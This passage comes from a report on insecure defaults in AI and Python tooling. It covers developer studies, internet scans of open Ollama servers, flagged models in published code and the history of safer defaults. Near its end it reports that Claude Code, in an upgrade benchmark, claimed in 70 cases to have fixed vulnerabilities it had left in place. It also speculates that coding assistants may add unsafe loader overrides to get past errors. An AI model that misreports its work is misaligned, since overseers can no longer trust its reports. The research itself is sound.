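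The main experiments on programmers measure whether their finished code is secure. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Yasemin Acar and colleagues tested how the design of an encryption library affects the people who use it. (An API is the set of functions a library offers programmers.) They recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and randomly assigned each to one of five libraries. The developers then wrote short programs for tasks such as encrypting text and storing a key.

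The libraries differed in how many decisions they left to the programmer. PyNaCl, which its developers designed to be simple, fixes the encryption method. PyCrypto offers several, and a programmer who doesn't pick one gets ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so an outsider can see patterns in the encrypted result. This insecure default is much like PyTorch's old one, because the short, obvious line of code works and nothing appears to be wrong.

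Simpler libraries kept developers from choosing insecure methods but did not prevent other mistakes, and developers struggled when a library lacked code examples or a safe way to store keys. Good documentation helped developers write working programs even with a complicated library, but it didn't make those programs more secure. In about 20% of the tasks that developers completed with working code, the code was insecure but they believed it was secure.

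That 20% is the most worrying result for anyone relying on opt-in protection, because people who think they are safe have no reason to look for a setting. But the experiment compared whole libraries, which differ in age, documentation and features as well as defaults, so it can't show what would happen if only PyCrypto's default changed. The developers also had no old encrypted files to worry about.

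Alena Naiakshina and colleagues studied a situation in which programmers may not think about security. They asked 40 computer science students to build the part of a website that registers new users, which involves storing passwords. A secure program stores a scrambled version from which an attacker can't easily recover the password. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely and gave the other half only the description of the website.

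Fourteen of the 20 students given the instruction attempted a secure solution. Only two of the 20 without it did, and neither succeeded. Some students used Spring, a web framework with a ready-made, opt-in function for secure password storage, but none of the uninstructed students protected the passwords with it.

When the researchers asked about this, many students said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a company. So in a 2019 study, Naiakshina and colleagues hired 43 freelance developers online and gave them a similar job. The freelancers didn't store passwords securely either unless asked to. Some who were asked used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and seemed to think it was encryption. In a 2020 replication, developers at German companies did better than the students and freelancers, but asking them to store passwords securely still made a significant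 difference.

These experiments varied the instructions, not a default, and all used one kind of task. They do support the narrower claim that when a customer doesn't mention security, many programmers deliver whatever works, including code that stores passwords exactly as users typed them. A framework that scrambled passwords by default would protect them even if the programmer never thought about how to store them, but not if the programmer bypassed the framework's password function.

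A library can also keep an unsafe default but warn programmers who use it. Peter Leo Gorski and colleagues tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018). They modified PyCrypto to show a warning in the programmer's console when code was insecure, with a suggested replacement where possible. The experiment had 53 participants, and 73% of those who received the advice fixed their code.

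This is an impressive result for a change that breaks nothing, although the sample was small and the conditions were favourable, with a short task and a fresh warning. Programmers at work often see pages of messages from libraries they didn't choose, and may learn to scroll past them. Even in the experiment, about a quarter of the people who received the advice left their code insecure, and that code still ran. A secure default would have protected them too, unless they overrode it.

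### When an assistant writes the line

AI coding assistants also influence programmers, who can accept a suggestion without deciding on each setting in it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, and some of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder at rephrasing their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

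Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*, in which 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C. The students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the students without one. The two studies used different tasks and languages, which may explain why their results differ. Both appeared in 2023 and tested models far weaker than the ones programmers use in 2026, so their error rates are out of date.

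An assistant's suggestion may still take the place of a default. If the assistant writes `weights_only=False`, a programmer who accepts the line gets the unrestricted loader, whatever PyTorch's default is. If the assistant omits the argument, the programmer gets that default, safe or not. An experiment testing this would need to record the setting in the suggested code as well as whether the finished program was secure.

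### How firmly a library's default would hold

A programmer who leaves out an argument usually doesn't see that there is a choice. The organ-donation experiment showed people a question and an answer they could change, whereas `torch.load("model.pt")` shows neither. Someone loading ordinary weights should therefore be even less likely to change a restricted loader than to opt out of a pension plan, because nothing prompts them to reconsider the loader.

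The situation reverses when a file won't load. The programmer now has an urgent error to fix and can override the default with one argument. The safe alternatives, such as converting the file or approving the types it contains, take longer and may need help from whoever made the file. None of the pension or organ-donation studies put people in this position. An employee who stays in a pension plan loses some take-home pay but can still do their job.

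Programmers also copy code. In a 2016 experiment, Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers four tasks and restricted which sources they could consult. Those who could use only Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, wrote significantly less secure code than those with the official documentation, but their code was more likely to work. Only 17% of the Stack Overflow discussions that participants visited contained secure code. Code that overrides a safe default can spread through copied examples to people who never needed the override. Projects added such overrides after PyTorch changed its default.

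A rough formula shows why copying could matter more than the error itself. Let b be the share of users whose work the new default blocks, o the share of those who respond with an override, and c the share of everyone else who copy an override from somewhere:

```
share protected = 1 − (b × o) − ((1 − b) × c)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted loader blocks 5% of users and half of them override it. If nobody else copies the override, 97.5% of users stay protected. If 10% of the others copy it, protection falls to about 88%, and most of the people who lost it had files that the restricted loader would have accepted. A setting that interrupts most users can lose even more protection without any copying. If permission prompts interrupt 90% of users and half of those turn them off, only 55% stay protected.

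The average default effect of 0.68 is little help in estimating these shares, because the overall result depends mostly on how many programmers never notice the setting and how many are blocked by it. Nearly all of the first group will keep the setting, while nearly all of the second may change it. A library's maintainers can reduce b by making the safe loader accept more kinds of file, and might reduce o by explaining a safe fix in the error message before mentioning the override.

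None of these experiments randomised a default in an AI framework. An experiment with 1,053 testers concerned a different decision, whether to approve a coding agent's actions. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign programmers one of two versions of a library that differ in one default, and give them a folder of model files, a few of which need the unrestricted loader. They could then record how many programmers switch the protection off, and whether those who do leave it off for the next file, which may not need the override.

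## Scans of public servers and studies of published code

Researchers can see what people do with defaults in real projects by scanning servers that answer requests over the internet and by studying code published on sites such as GitHub.

### How a scan finds a model server

A server program listens on one or more numbered ports at a network address, and Ollama usually uses port 11434. A scanner can try that port on every public address and read the reply, which for Ollama includes the words "Ollama is running". Search engines such as FOFA collect these replies into an index of the internet's servers.

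Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 frameworks by port, page title and similar features, and checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, the figure that *InferD* cites. Almost half were Ollama servers. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 sites built with FastAPI. Many people use these general Python tools without a language model, so the total somewhat overstates the number of language-model services.

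A scanner tests whether a server requires a login by sending a request with no password or key. An open server returns the status code 200 and an answer, while a protected one usually returns 401 or 403. Hou and colleagues took 158 kinds of request from the frameworks' documentation and tried them on a sample of each framework's services, large enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points.

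| Framework | Services found | Sample | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI, an image-generation tool | 15,219 | 375 | 11.2% |
| vLLM, a model server | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |

Applying each sample's rate to its framework's total gives about 133,000 services that answered without a login. About 125,000 of these were Ollama servers, so the widespread lack of authentication found in this study is mostly limited to one program.

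A service that didn't answer may still have had no login. It could have gone offline since FOFA indexed it, or used a different path for its requests. The detailed results for Ollama are also hard to interpret. Requests to list the models worked on 75% of the sampled servers, requests to generate text on 57%, and requests for the version number on only 2%. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had partly locked their servers down. But badly formed test requests or a filter in front of the server seem more likely, because Ollama's local interface has no login for any of these functions, and few operators would hide a version number while leaving text generation open to strangers.

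### Why the counts for Ollama differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from a few thousand to well over 100,000. In the latest count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 open servers (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). *Silent Brothers*, an earlier joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days.

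| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in FOFA's index on 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Hosts seen more than 100 times in that period | About 23,000 |
| Cornelißen, reporting Rapid7's scan | Open servers on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

A long project counts every server that was open at any point while it ran, including the 36% of hosts that SentinelLABS saw only once. A one-day scan misses most of those. But even the hosts that SentinelLABS saw repeatedly outnumber Rapid7's servers three to one. Either many servers had closed, or the two projects also differed in coverage or in what they counted as an open server. The gap isn't good evidence that exposure is falling. Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, according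 to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Decoys also add to the counts. *InferD* imitates an Ollama server and returns a believable list of models but runs none of them. A scanner could detect the decoy by sending a question that takes some reasoning to answer. Rapid7 could not use this test because it sent no prompts to the models it found, which was considerate to the servers' owners.

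*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a broader scan by Mysterium VPN that found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login. The 2% figure may understate how many were protected, since some applications put their login form on an ordinary web page.

The strongest evidence that open servers come to harm is in their lists of models. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in Rapid7's study, or 54.8%, the list showed signs that a stranger had accessed the server. A marker with a name such as `zzvitals-beacon` appeared on 3,091 servers, and 1,817 had models that came from a bare network address. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so those servers had probably stayed open for months without anyone noticing. The true share could be higher, because a visitor can delete an entry afterwards.

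Strangers find new servers quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoy servers online, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information about the servers, for example by listing models or checking versions, and only about 6% of the addresses sent any request for a model to generate output.

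### Documentation as a second default

Ollama listens only on the loopback address by default, so Hou and colleagues are wrong to write that the default is open to the public. *InferD* describes the default correctly, but overstates the case by calling listening on every network interface (0.0.0.0) the recommended setup for several users. Ollama's instructions use 0.0.0.0 as the worked example of how to set an environment variable on a Mac or on Linux. They don't say that several users need it or that anyone should prefer it.

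An example can work much like a default, because someone who wants to reach a model from a second computer looks up the setting and copies the example line, value included. Ollama's *FAQ* has included 0.0.0.0 as an example value since October 2023. Its Windows instructions name the variable but don't give a value.

The case for calling documentation a second default is stronger with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated packages called containers. The command in Ollama's *Docker* page connects the container to the outside with the first of these options. The second is a safer version:

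```
-p 11434:11434              # other machines can connect
-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434    # only this machine can connect
```

A user who copies the official command never types 0.0.0.0 and may not realise there was an address to choose. Cornelißen explains that blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because Docker routes the traffic around it. Ollama (2023) published the same command when it announced the Docker image that October.

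Ollama's examples for remote access through nginx, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel forward requests without adding a login. Other projects copy such examples. Drupal's guide for site builders, *How to set up a provider*, cites the Ollama FAQ for the 0.0.0.0 setting and tells readers to open port 11434 in their firewall.

Making the example commands in the documentation safer would be easy and would break no existing installations, whereas changing the program's behaviour might break many. But the edit would protect only people who set up a server afterwards, and it wouldn't correct copies on other sites. It is also unclear how many open servers were set up from copied examples.

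### Flagged models in published code

Code is more informative than an open port because it shows whether the programmer set an option or left it out. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied code that refers to risky models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing trained models. They started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. A flag can mean that the file may run code when it loads, that a particular input triggers hidden behaviour in the model, or that the model contains unsafe operations that run during use.

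Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of these models. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories (the folders that hold a project's code). Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces (applications that Hugging Face hosts for the public) and in repositories that produced 185 software packages.

These numbers measure possible exposure. Automated scanners flagged the models, so a flagged model may not be malicious, and code that mentions a model may never load it. The most frequently mentioned flagged model is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself, which appears 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests.

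To find out how programmers use the models, Nguyen and colleagues set aside test files and everything not written in Python. This left 1,156 files in 817 repositories. They replaced every flagged name with the same marker, so that a computer could recognise it in any project. A simplified example might look like this:

```
name = "UNSAFE_MODEL_NAME"
path = hf_hub_download(name, "model.pt")
if not already_loaded:
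    model = torch.load(path)
```

An analysis tool called Joern then turned each file into a graph. The nodes include values, function calls and conditions, and the links show how they affect one another. Here one chain of links runs from the marker through the download to `torch.load`, and another link connects the condition to the call it controls. The researchers kept the parts of each graph connected to the marker and gave similar nodes the same label, so that different variable names wouldn't hide a shared structure. For each framework, an algorithm then looked for the 50 most common connected pieces that included the marker.

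This produced 809 patterns, or 195 after the researchers removed those that were part of a larger one. They sorted the patterns into four groups:

- The model's name goes straight into a function that downloads or loads it.
- The name passes through a variable first.
- The name passes through a function that the programmer wrote.
- A condition decides whether the program uses the model.

None of the patterns checked who had made a file or whether someone had altered it. Their conditions dealt with practical matters, such as whether the program already had a copy. Because the algorithm searched for frequent patterns, this result shows that such checks are uncommon, but the algorithm could have missed them in a few careful projects.

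### Missing safeguards and inherited formats

Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether code loaded flagged models in a way that matched the reported danger. Focusing on five frameworks, they found 554 relevant paths from a model's name to a loading function and judged 553 of them vulnerable.

| How the code loaded the model | Paths |
|---|---|
| Through a function without a safeguard against code hidden in the file | 272 |
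| Through a function with such a safeguard, which the code left out or switched off | 261 |
| Through Keras or TensorFlow, without protection against unsafe operations in the model | 20 |

The 272 paths in the first row use convenience functions such as `YOLO`, which loads image-recognition models by calling PyTorch's loader internally, so `YOLO`'s developers choose the loading behaviour.

The 261 paths in the second row are harder to interpret because they mix calls that leave out a safeguard such as `weights_only` with calls that switch it off. Nguyen and colleagues count leaving out `weights_only` as unsafe, but PyTorch has used the restricted loader in that case since version 2.6, and they don't report which version each project used. They also describe Keras's `safe_mode` option as dangerous when it is False, but count 16 calls that leave it out. So 553 probably overstates the number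 of unprotected paths.

In 48 places, programmers removed a protection by switching on an option that lets downloaded model code run. The study shows that programmers both rely on defaults and disable safeguards, but it does not show which is more common.

One of the flagged models, a sentiment classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative, shows how an old format can spread. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and it appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other developers have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on their own data, to make 24 new models. Only four of these use SafeTensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without pickle's ability to run code, while the other 20 kept the older format.

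The developers of the 20 models in the older format may not have chosen it deliberately. A developer who fine-tunes a model usually saves the result with a function that has its own default format. The developers could have kept the old format because they needed it, because their version of the library wrote it automatically, or because they copied a script that specified it. Most of the 24 models had not been scanned, so the format doesn't show how many inherited a real threat.

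Nguyen and colleagues also found that many frameworks download models through the same few functions. They suggest that these functions should warn users who request a flagged model. A warning there would reach users of many frameworks without breaking working code.

### AI-written code as a carrier of old defaults

AI coding assistants also help old defaults persist. They learn from published code, much of which predates any recent change to a library. If most of the examples call `torch.load` with only a file name, an assistant will tend to do the same. This is harmless with a current version of PyTorch.

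Other habits would bring back the old behaviour. Projects often list the exact library versions they need, and an assistant trained on many such lists might specify a version of PyTorch from before the change. The loading line would look the same as in a safe project, but it would use the unrestricted loader. An assistant might also have learned `weights_only=False` from projects that added it to get past an error, and might use it for files that don't need it. Either habit could become more common, because programmers publish code that assistants helped to write, and developers may train later assistants on that code.

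An assistant could break this cycle by reading the current documentation or checking the installed version, because it would have less need to rely on old examples. But one that runs its code and sees a loading error might do worse by adding the override, as a hurried programmer would.

The figures from Nguyen and colleagues don't separate code that people wrote from code that assistants wrote, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens. In a direct test, researchers would ask several assistants, without mentioning security, to write model-loading programs, then record the arguments, the versions requested and the loader that actually runs. They would have to include tasks in which the first attempt fails, because an assistant may respond to the failure by replacing a safe line with an unsafe one.

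### Telling a default from a choice or an old version

An unprotected program can have at least three explanations. Its user may never have thought about the setting, may have considered the old default and preferred it, or may have an old version of a library whose developers have since fixed the problem. With PyTorch, what happens depends on both the code and the installed version:

| Code | Before version 2.6 | Version 2.6 or later |
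|---|---|---|
| Leaves out `weights_only` | Unrestricted loader | Restricted loader |
| Sets it to True | Restricted loader | Restricted loader |
| Sets it to False | Unrestricted loader | Unrestricted loader |

A code search that ignores software versions can find code that relies on a default, but it can't show what the default was in the version used. A server scan usually provides less information. Rapid7 found 55 Ollama servers whose model lists contained encoded file paths, a sign that someone had tried to read private files. The method resembled an attack that Ollama blocked in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 didn't know which versions these servers ran, so it couldn't tell whether any of the attempts would have worked.

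Scans occasionally reveal a setting. Hou and colleagues report that 41% of the ComfyUI servers that disclosed system details were reachable because they had been started with the option `--listen 0.0.0.0`. A person or an installation script must have supplied that option, though a person may have copied it from a guide without knowing what it did.

Comparing the same projects before and after a default changes would separate the explanations better. GitHub keeps old versions of files, including lists of library versions, so researchers could follow projects through an upgrade to PyTorch 2.6. Before the upgrade, developers may have omitted the argument because they didn't care which loader they used or because they preferred the old one. Afterwards, anyone who still wants the old loader has to request it, so the remaining omissions come mostly from people who find the new default good enough.

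Projects that didn't upgrade would serve as a comparison group, because some programmers would have added protection anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of projects using the unrestricted loader falls from 90% to 20% among those that upgrade, and from 90% to 85% among the rest:

```
effect of upgrading = (90 − 20) − (90 − 85) = 65 percentage points
```

This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Maintainers who upgrade promptly may also be more careful about security, so researchers should match projects by age, size and activity. If maintainers upgraded, hit an error and went back to the old version, researchers should still count their project in the upgraded group. Going back is one effect of the new default, and grouping projects by their current version would hide it.

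If only 40% of the projects in this example upgrade, 59% of all projects still use the unrestricted loader. Eight of those 59 percentage points come from upgraded projects that override the new default, and the other 51 come from projects that never installed it. A new default can therefore work well in the projects that install it and still leave most projects unprotected. Slow upgrading is a realistic worry. Pogorelec reports that Censys found little change in the oldest software versions on the internet during the nine months when exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63%.

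## What maintainers and developers report about breaking changes

Many developers delay upgrading, often because they expect a new release to break something. Maintainers know this but disagree about how much effort to put into avoiding breaking changes.

### Who pays for a change

In *When and How to Make Breaking Changes* (2021), Bogart, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 28 developers: nine who worked on Eclipse, a platform for programming tools, eleven who wrote packages for the statistics language R, and eight who published JavaScript packages through npm. Twenty-four said they avoid breaking their users' code when they can. Twelve described breaking it anyway to clean up old code, such as badly named functions or designs they had come to regret. Making a default safer isn't among the main reasons the study lists for breaking changes, so applying these findings to security requires some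 extrapolation.

Eclipse's written rule for maintainers is "do not break existing Clients". They keep old functions working beside the new ones, and add-ons written ten years earlier often still run. One function marked obsolete in 2004 was still in the code in 2020. Maintainers also described drawbacks. One recalled a package in which almost half the functions were obsolete, and another said that people no longer build new kinds of editor on Eclipse because its old interfaces don't attract them.

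On npm, maintainers may make breaking changes as long as the version number shows it. Users can keep an old version for as long as they like, and one project can contain two versions of the same package. An npm developer advised anyone hurt by a breaking change to request the exact old version, which would "postpone your problem until the day that you need some new thing". Users who do this may later have to deal with the breaking change to get a security fix.

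CRAN, the main repository for R, requires the newest version of each package to work with the newest version of all the others. It tests an update against the packages that depend on it. If the update breaks any of them, the maintainer has to warn their authors, who typically get a few weeks to adapt their packages before CRAN may archive them. The rule doesn't cover code outside CRAN, which includes most users' code.

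The last column of this table is an inference from these rules, since the interviews weren't about defaults.

| Community | Who does most of the work | Likely course of a default change |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | Maintainers, who preserve the old behaviour | Slow, or a safer function added beside the old one |
| npm | Users, when they choose to upgrade | Quick to publish, but absent from projects that stay on old versions |
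| CRAN | Package authors on both sides, under central checks | A few weeks within the repository, with no help for outside scripts |

PyTorch's change to its file loader was closest to the npm approach. The change broke some users' code, but they could stay on the old version or use the override.

Bogart and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey in 2016. Of the 2,321 participants, 932 finished, and the analysis covers 18 communities with at least 15 respondents each. Respondents in almost every community valued stability, but what they did about it varied. Eclipse developers were the most willing to compromise a design for compatibility, and Rust developers the least. Few values correlated strongly with any particular practice, so a community's stated commitment to stability is weak evidence of how it will treat a default.

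Python respondents most often gave their highest rating to replicability, the ability to run old code again with exactly the same behaviour. For people who value this, it is reasonable to dislike any changed default, even a safer one. However, the survey is ten years old, and most respondents published packages themselves. People who only use AI libraries may care about different things.

### What a version number promises

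Semantic versioning is a numbering scheme meant to warn users about breaking changes. A version such as 2.5.1 has a major, a minor and a patch number. Maintainers raise the patch number for fixes, the minor number for new features that leave existing code working, and the major number for changes that break it. Under these rules, PyTorch's loader change should have come out in version 3.0, but it came out in 2.6. A major release would have given users a clearer warning, but it would also have put the protection in the kind of release that cautious users delay longest.

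Maintainers often break the promise. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, many of them about Maven, a system for sharing Java packages. One study found at least one breaking change in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases. A later study found breaking changes in about 20% of minor and patch releases combined, with a large improvement between 2005 and 2018. Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the projects that used the packages, because most projects use a small part of any library.

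The tools behind such counts mostly compare the names and inputs of functions in two versions. They can miss a changed default because the names and inputs may stay the same. Chen and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. Version 0.22 changed the default for `gamma`, a setting that controls how closely one kind of classifier fits its training data. In the example, accuracy rose from 5% to 82% with no change to the user's code and no error message. Despite the improvement, a researcher who had published the old result could no longer reproduce it without knowing what had changed. The study found that 35% of projects using scikit-learn, and 21% of those using the data library pandas, were vulnerable to such changes.

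Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCREQ*, tested upgrades on 34 Python projects for machine learning and scientific computing. They upgraded one library at a time to each of its later releases, then ran one of the project's scripts. Of 2,095 upgrades, 140 produced an installation error. The other 1,955 installed, but 368 of those (18.8%) then crashed the program. In one case, a project failed because an old release of scikit-learn, not the project's own code, imported a function that a new release of SciPy had dropped.

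The 18.8% figure counts each crash separately, and once a library drops a function, the same project may crash with every later release. The figure therefore isn't the chance that the next release will break a project. In the Maven research, 4.35% of upgrades to the next release broke the project, compared with 11.58% of upgrades straight to the latest one, so putting off an upgrade tends to make it harder. The Python test may also have missed some damage, because it checked for crashes and would have passed a program whose results had silently changed.

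### How long a safer release takes to arrive

*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that packages took a median of 151 days to adopt an available security fix, based on 46,536 cases. AI projects can be much faster. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), half of the version updates came within 11 days of a safe release. Yet 75.8% of the language models that listed their required packages included at least one vulnerable version. Both delays leave out projects that never upgraded, so active AI projects may respond within days while abandoned ones stay vulnerable indefinitely.

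*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) gives a bleaker picture, based on data from customers of Snyk, a company that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Between April and September 2026, 94% of the vulnerabilities Snyk found had a known fix, but customers had resolved only about 10%. Snyk sells tools for fixing these vulnerabilities. It also counts a vulnerability once for every project affected, so a few customers with many neglected projects could lower the resolved share. Java accounts for nearly two thirds of the findings and Python for about a tenth.

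Calling a release a security fix may not speed up its adoption much. According to *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), Maven projects adopt fixes during routine updates rather than in response to vulnerability announcements. Where the researchers could trace an upgrade's history, most of the delay came before anyone had proposed it. Only 7 of the 69 upgrade proposals from software bots mentioned the vulnerability.

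Delays in Maven are an imperfect guide to Python. In Bogart and colleagues' 2016 data, Maven packages almost always specified one exact version of each library they used. Python packages specified no version for 44% of their libraries and only a minimum for another 35%. Someone who installs such a package on a new computer will usually get the latest release of each library, with its new defaults, without choosing to, but a computer that already has an older release can keep it for years.

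### The security problems that AI developers report

Incompatibility also comes up often in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, the December 2025 study of problems that AI developers report. Its researchers collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and a trained classifier marked 312,868 as related to security. They then read a sample, discarded the 13% that the classifier had mislabeled, and sorted the problems in the remaining 753 posts under 32 codes. A post could have several codes.

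| Group of problems | Mentions | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible files, libraries or systems | 325 | 34.5% |
| Code execution, including unsafe file loading | 229 | 22.6% |
| Insecure or untrusted packages | 201 | 24.0% |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 182 | 21.7% |
| Memory and other resources | 162 | 17.9% |

Insecure defaults and user misconfigurations are the most common of the three categories of problem in the study's deployment group, so they account for between 61 and 180 of its 1,525 mentions, or roughly 4% to 12%. The study doesn't show that they are the most common problem overall. One user called automatic downloading in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, a "security hole". The study counted 85 mentions of unsafe file loading, the danger in PyTorch's old default, under a different heading.

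Incompatibility ranks first partly because the researchers define security issues broadly. They count a crash as a security issue if it makes a system unavailable, even when nobody attacked it. Unsafe defaults would rank higher under a narrower definition. Still, the developers in this sample discussed incompatible software more than unsafe defaults, and maintainers hear those complaints.

### Compatibility as a protection

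Defenders of compatibility can argue that it helps security. If upgrades never break anything, users can install all of them, and maintainers can fix a vulnerability once, in the latest version. Eclipse projects, for example, rarely issue fixes for old releases, and Bogart and colleagues presume that this is because they can tell everyone to upgrade. After a breaking change, some users pin the old version, meaning that they tell the installer to use only that version. They then miss every later fix, including fixes for worse problems than the one that prompted the change. They also can't count on fixes to the old version, since only about 6% of Python packages released an update to an older series in 2016.

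Two R maintainers described how well-intended changes can harm users. One said that even a small change "improves 90% of people's lives, but makes 10% of people's lives worse". Another worried that an improved statistical method would give different results and make research harder to reproduce.

Some of the upgrade data support this argument. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite an analysis of 306 updates that bots proposed to Maven projects and developers rejected after discussion. Incompatibility concerns came up in 51.3% of them. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) suggests that Java developers are cautious because libraries have broken semantic versioning rules in the past. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, found that pinning left projects with substantial problems from outdated, vulnerable and conflicting packages.

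But compatible fixes wouldn't remove most of the delay. About three quarters of the fixes in Snyk's data need only a minor or patch upgrade, and customers still leave around nine in ten vulnerabilities open. Fear of breakage could explain some of that, since minor releases can break code, but it doesn't easily explain why so much of the delay in Maven came before anyone had proposed the upgrade. Lack of time or attention seems at least as likely an explanation.

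People also pin versions to protect themselves from malicious releases, and they would have no reason to remove those pins even if updates never broke anything. Attackers once published versions of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models, that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Projects that always took the latest release could have been infected, but a project pinned to an earlier version would have been safe.

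Keeping the old behaviour available can slow the move to the new one. In Pharo, a small programming language, projects took a median of 20 days to respond when a new function fully replaced an old one, but 47 days when the old one remained valid, according to Chen and colleagues. A safer loader would probably also spread slowly if the unsafe one remained available.

Whether a breaking change does more good than harm depends on how many users it drives to pin. Let b be the share who pin, d the yearly harm that the new default prevents for each user who upgrades, and f the yearly harm that each pinned user suffers from missing other fixes. The change reduces total harm if:

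```
(1 − b) × d  >  b × f
```

If 5% of users pin the old release, the change is worthwhile unless each of them loses more than 19 times as much from missed fixes as each other user gains from the new default. If 20% pin, the limit falls to four times. A setting that restores the old behaviour considerably weakens the argument for compatibility, because users who need that behaviour can still upgrade and receive other fixes. The setting helps only if they find it before they give up on the upgrade.

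AI agents may also make upgrades easier. Pasiunaite and colleagues set up 307 upgrades in 43 real projects, each of which had to remove known vulnerabilities without breaking the project or its tests. Changing the version number alone worked for 46.9% of them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 59.6% on its own and 77.5% when given the results of Snyk's scan, while Snyk's agent completed 90.2%. Snyk designed both the benchmark and the winning agent, and it chose projects whose existing tests mostly passed. Only 99 of the 767 candidates met its conditions, so many real projects would give an agent much less to check its work against.

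Major upgrades remained harder for all three agents. Claude Code left the vulnerability in place in 107 of its 124 failures without the scan, and in 70 of those 107 it reported that it had fixed the problem.

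## How older software replaced insecure defaults

Maintainers who decide that a safer default is worth some breakage must still choose how to introduce it. Some change the default for everyone at once, while others warn users first, leave existing customers on the old default, or act only after a wave of attacks. Most of the well-documented cases come from general-purpose software, though many AI projects depend on two of the packages involved, NumPy and PyYAML.

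### Immediate changes in Python and NumPy

When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate. The program should check that the certificate names the right site and that a trusted authority signed it, because encryption is little use if the program has connected to an impostor. Python's built-in web clients used to skip both checks, so anyone who controlled part of the network between the program and the server could read and alter the traffic despite the encryption.

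*PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014) proposed that Python check HTTPS certificates by default. Many users were shocked to learn that the checks were missing, and researchers kept filing vulnerability reports against applications whose developers hadn't allowed for this. A popular alternative library, requests, already made the checks by default, which suggested that users would tolerate them. The proposal doesn't explain why Python's developers had left the checks out.

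The change arrived in Python 2.7.9 and 3.4.3. Version 2.7 was a long-term maintenance line, so its users had particular reason to expect stability. Peterson (2014), in a mailing-list thread on *PEP 476*, quotes Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, as supporting the change there only once programmers had a simple way to turn the check off. They got one for single connections:

```
context = ssl._create_unverified_context()
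urllib.urlopen("https://no-valid-cert", context=context)
```

The word "unverified" tells a reader what the programmer has given up.

Gaynor argued that the newly failing connections had been broken all along, because users who typed "https" weren't getting the security they expected. This is a good argument for connections over the open internet, but inside companies, administrators often ran servers with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. In the same thread, Coghlan (2014) called relying on the internal network to be protected a terrible idea but an incredibly common one.

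*PEP 493* (Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg, 2015) describes the new check as a significant barrier to these organisations installing the latest 2.7 releases. Administrators couldn't always add the override, because some applications came without source code. Python 2.7.12 therefore let them turn the check off from outside the program by setting the environment variable `PYTHONHTTPSVERIFY` to 0. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, added the check to an older version of Python but left it off until an administrator enabled it. Evidence about the total damage is anecdotal. The Python developer vstinner (2019) recalled that the change broke some applications, but didn't say how many.

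NumPy, the main Python library for arrays of numbers, made a similar switch in April 2019. Its arrays can hold arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy saves to files using pickle. Calling `np.load` on such a file could therefore run hidden code, even if the programmer had never heard of pickle. From version 1.16.3, `np.load` refuses to load these files unless the caller passes `allow_pickle=True`. The NumPy project describes this as a backwards incompatible change in response to a vulnerability report, CVE-2019-6446.

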